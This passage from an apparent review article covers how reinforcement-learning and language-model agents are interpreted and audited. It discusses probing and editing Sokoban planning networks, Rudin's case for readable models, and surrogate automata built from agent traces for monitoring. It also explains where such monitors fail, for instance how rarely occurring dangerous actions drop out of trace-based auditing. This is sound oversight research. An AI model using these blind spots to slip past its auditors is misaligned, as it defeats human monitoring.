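| Box's | Trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Results from the random directions varied widely between draws, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the trained directions worked better in all six comparisons. This is good evidence that the network acts on the plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples of routes that changed.

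### From probes to weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, were able to read a similar network's plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. In some of them, a high number means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction, such as right. They identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan for the agent or the boxes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of solved puzzles by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels cut it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

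They also changed the channels to make the agent take a different action. This succeeded in 86.3 percent of cases with the channels for box movements and 53.2 percent with those for the agent's own movements, compared with 82.5 and 20.7 percent with the corresponding probes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A channel inside a network can therefore help predict the plan even if the network does not use it, much as the clock was predictive although the trading policy did not use it.

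Part of the planning procedure can be read from the weights. Some weights extend a route by one square in its current direction, and others let it turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that travel back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

This explains a preference that a surrogate could only describe. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route tends to connect the box to the target first. The penalty of 0.1 points per step might suggest that the agent compares the routes' lengths, but the channels don't represent length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this finding to make the agent choose the longer route. They also strengthened the weights that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, after which a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 puzzle.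 Recordings of ordinary play would not have suggested either change.

The account is incomplete because Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They analysed one network in detail, although they found the main mechanisms in four others. The network's grid-shaped memory makes it unusually easy to interpret. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a version of Pacman and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

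### Rudin's objection

If a surrogate can be wrong in all these ways, it may be better to use a policy that doesn't need one. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, in machine learning generally, important decisions should come from models people can read. She reasoned that an explanation that differs from the model must be wrong in some cases, and that one that never differed could replace the model.

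The objection is stronger in reinforcement learning, where small errors add up over an episode. Even where the surrogate's actions match the agent's, its explanation of them may be wrong.

A readable policy doesn't have this problem. If someone had trained a short list of rules on CoinRun and it had learned to go right, a reader could have seen, before anyone moved the coin, that no rule mentioned it. A reader of a surrogate with the same rules couldn't tell whether the network behind it looks for the coin. Vidal and Ferry quote the line "understandable models have understandable flaws" from a later summary of the argument by Rudin and others.

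Many different models can perform equally well, which makes surrogates unreliable guides to a network's reasons but also supports Rudin's proposal. Vidal and Ferry call this the Rashomon effect and note that it lets engineers choose a readable model without losing performance, provided one of the good models is readable, which depends on the task. They also report that single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks. VIPER's tree for the running robot has 9,757 nodes, which suggests a similar difficulty in control.

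### What a surrogate still offers

Defenders of surrogates can reply that many agents already exist, and that the people who need to check them may not control how they were trained. An outside auditor may have only a log of the agent's behaviour, or permission to send it test inputs. Saulières explains that model-agnostic methods treat the agent as a black box, so they work without its weights. A log is enough to fit a surrogate, but testing the surrogate's explanations by intervention requires querying the agent.

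During operation, a monitor could compare the surrogate's action with the network's at every step and withhold the explanation whenever they differ. This would catch wrong predictions, but it would miss cases where the surrogate predicts the right action for the wrong reason. Fidelity measured in advance is weak evidence of how closely the surrogate will match the network in situations unlike those tested.

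A more ambitious reply is to put a verified surrogate in control, as Delgrange and colleagues' guarantees require. Doing so largely accepts Rudin's argument, since the network becomes a means of training a simpler model. Replacing the network also doesn't correct what it learned, so a surrogate copied from the CoinRun agent could provably avoid every obstacle and still run past the coin.

Verification doesn't always need a surrogate, however. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) query the network in each state it can reach and follow only the action it chooses. This produces the exact Markov chain for the network's policy, which a model checker can then check. They also examine which neurons tend to be active together in the states relevant to a safety property. Building the chain requires a complete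 model of the environment and few enough reachable states to list. The neuron patterns are correlations, so showing what drives a choice would require interventions like those in the Sokoban studies.

### Agents built on language models

The networks in these studies are small. The Sokoban players have three layers of 32 channels and were trained on boards of at most 10 × 10 squares, and the recurrent Atari networks have 32 memory units. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to extract surrogates from much larger agents, in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools. They record the agent's steps at a coarse level, such as "search" or "edit", and ignore the network's internals.

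*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds finite-state machines from twelve public datasets of such recordings. The method replaces each message with one of 6 to 42 activity labels and merges all points in the recordings that follow the same activity. If an agent searches, edits, searches again and then runs the program, both searches become one state, with arrows to "edit" and "run". Each machine has one state per activity plus a starting state, for a total of 7 to 43 states.

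These machines are useful for monitoring. Features calculated from them ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one up to 94 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Cho and colleagues also gave the machine to a language model as context. The model predicted an agent's next step better than it did with an existing method on all eight datasets they compared, and significantly better on six.

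On one set of customer-service tasks, a single machine built from recordings of four language models could replay every model's runs without a missing step. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and instructions shape an agent's behaviour more than the language model does. But merging preserves every sequence used to build the machine, apart from rare transitions that they remove afterwards, so a machine built from all four models should accept nearly everything the models did. The replay score also does not measure how often each model takes each path. Because one machine fits four different networks, the result illustrates the limits of matching behaviour. Cho and colleagues say that they recover a machine for the recordings, not the process that generated them.

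The method is particularly weak at capturing rare behaviour. By its formula, about 693 recordings of a coding agent are enough to observe, with 95 percent probability, every transition that occurs in at least 1 percent of runs. But a transition that occurs in one run in 1,000 has an even chance of being absent from that many recordings, and if it appears only once, the method normally deletes it as a digression. It therefore has only about a 15 percent chance of appearing in two or more runs and being kept, even if it is the dangerous action an auditor most needs to know about.

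*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) fitted Markov chains to an agent that tests computers for security weaknesses, using 20 runs on each of 12 practice machines. The same language model that controlled the agent also discretised the runs by sorting the agent's actions and the computer's responses into categories. Some of these categories include judgements about whether a response was useful, and a reader could easily mistake such a label for something the agent had recognised at the time.

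In one task, the chain shows that the agent finished immediately in 30 percent of cases after receiving the information it needed, and otherwise took further exploratory steps. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call these steps inefficient but say they don't know exactly why the agent takes one of them. The agent may have overlooked the information, or it may have been checking what it received. The chain can't distinguish these explanations because its probabilities are the same under both. Restarting the agent from the same point with the response reworded, or with the check already done, would help to separate them.
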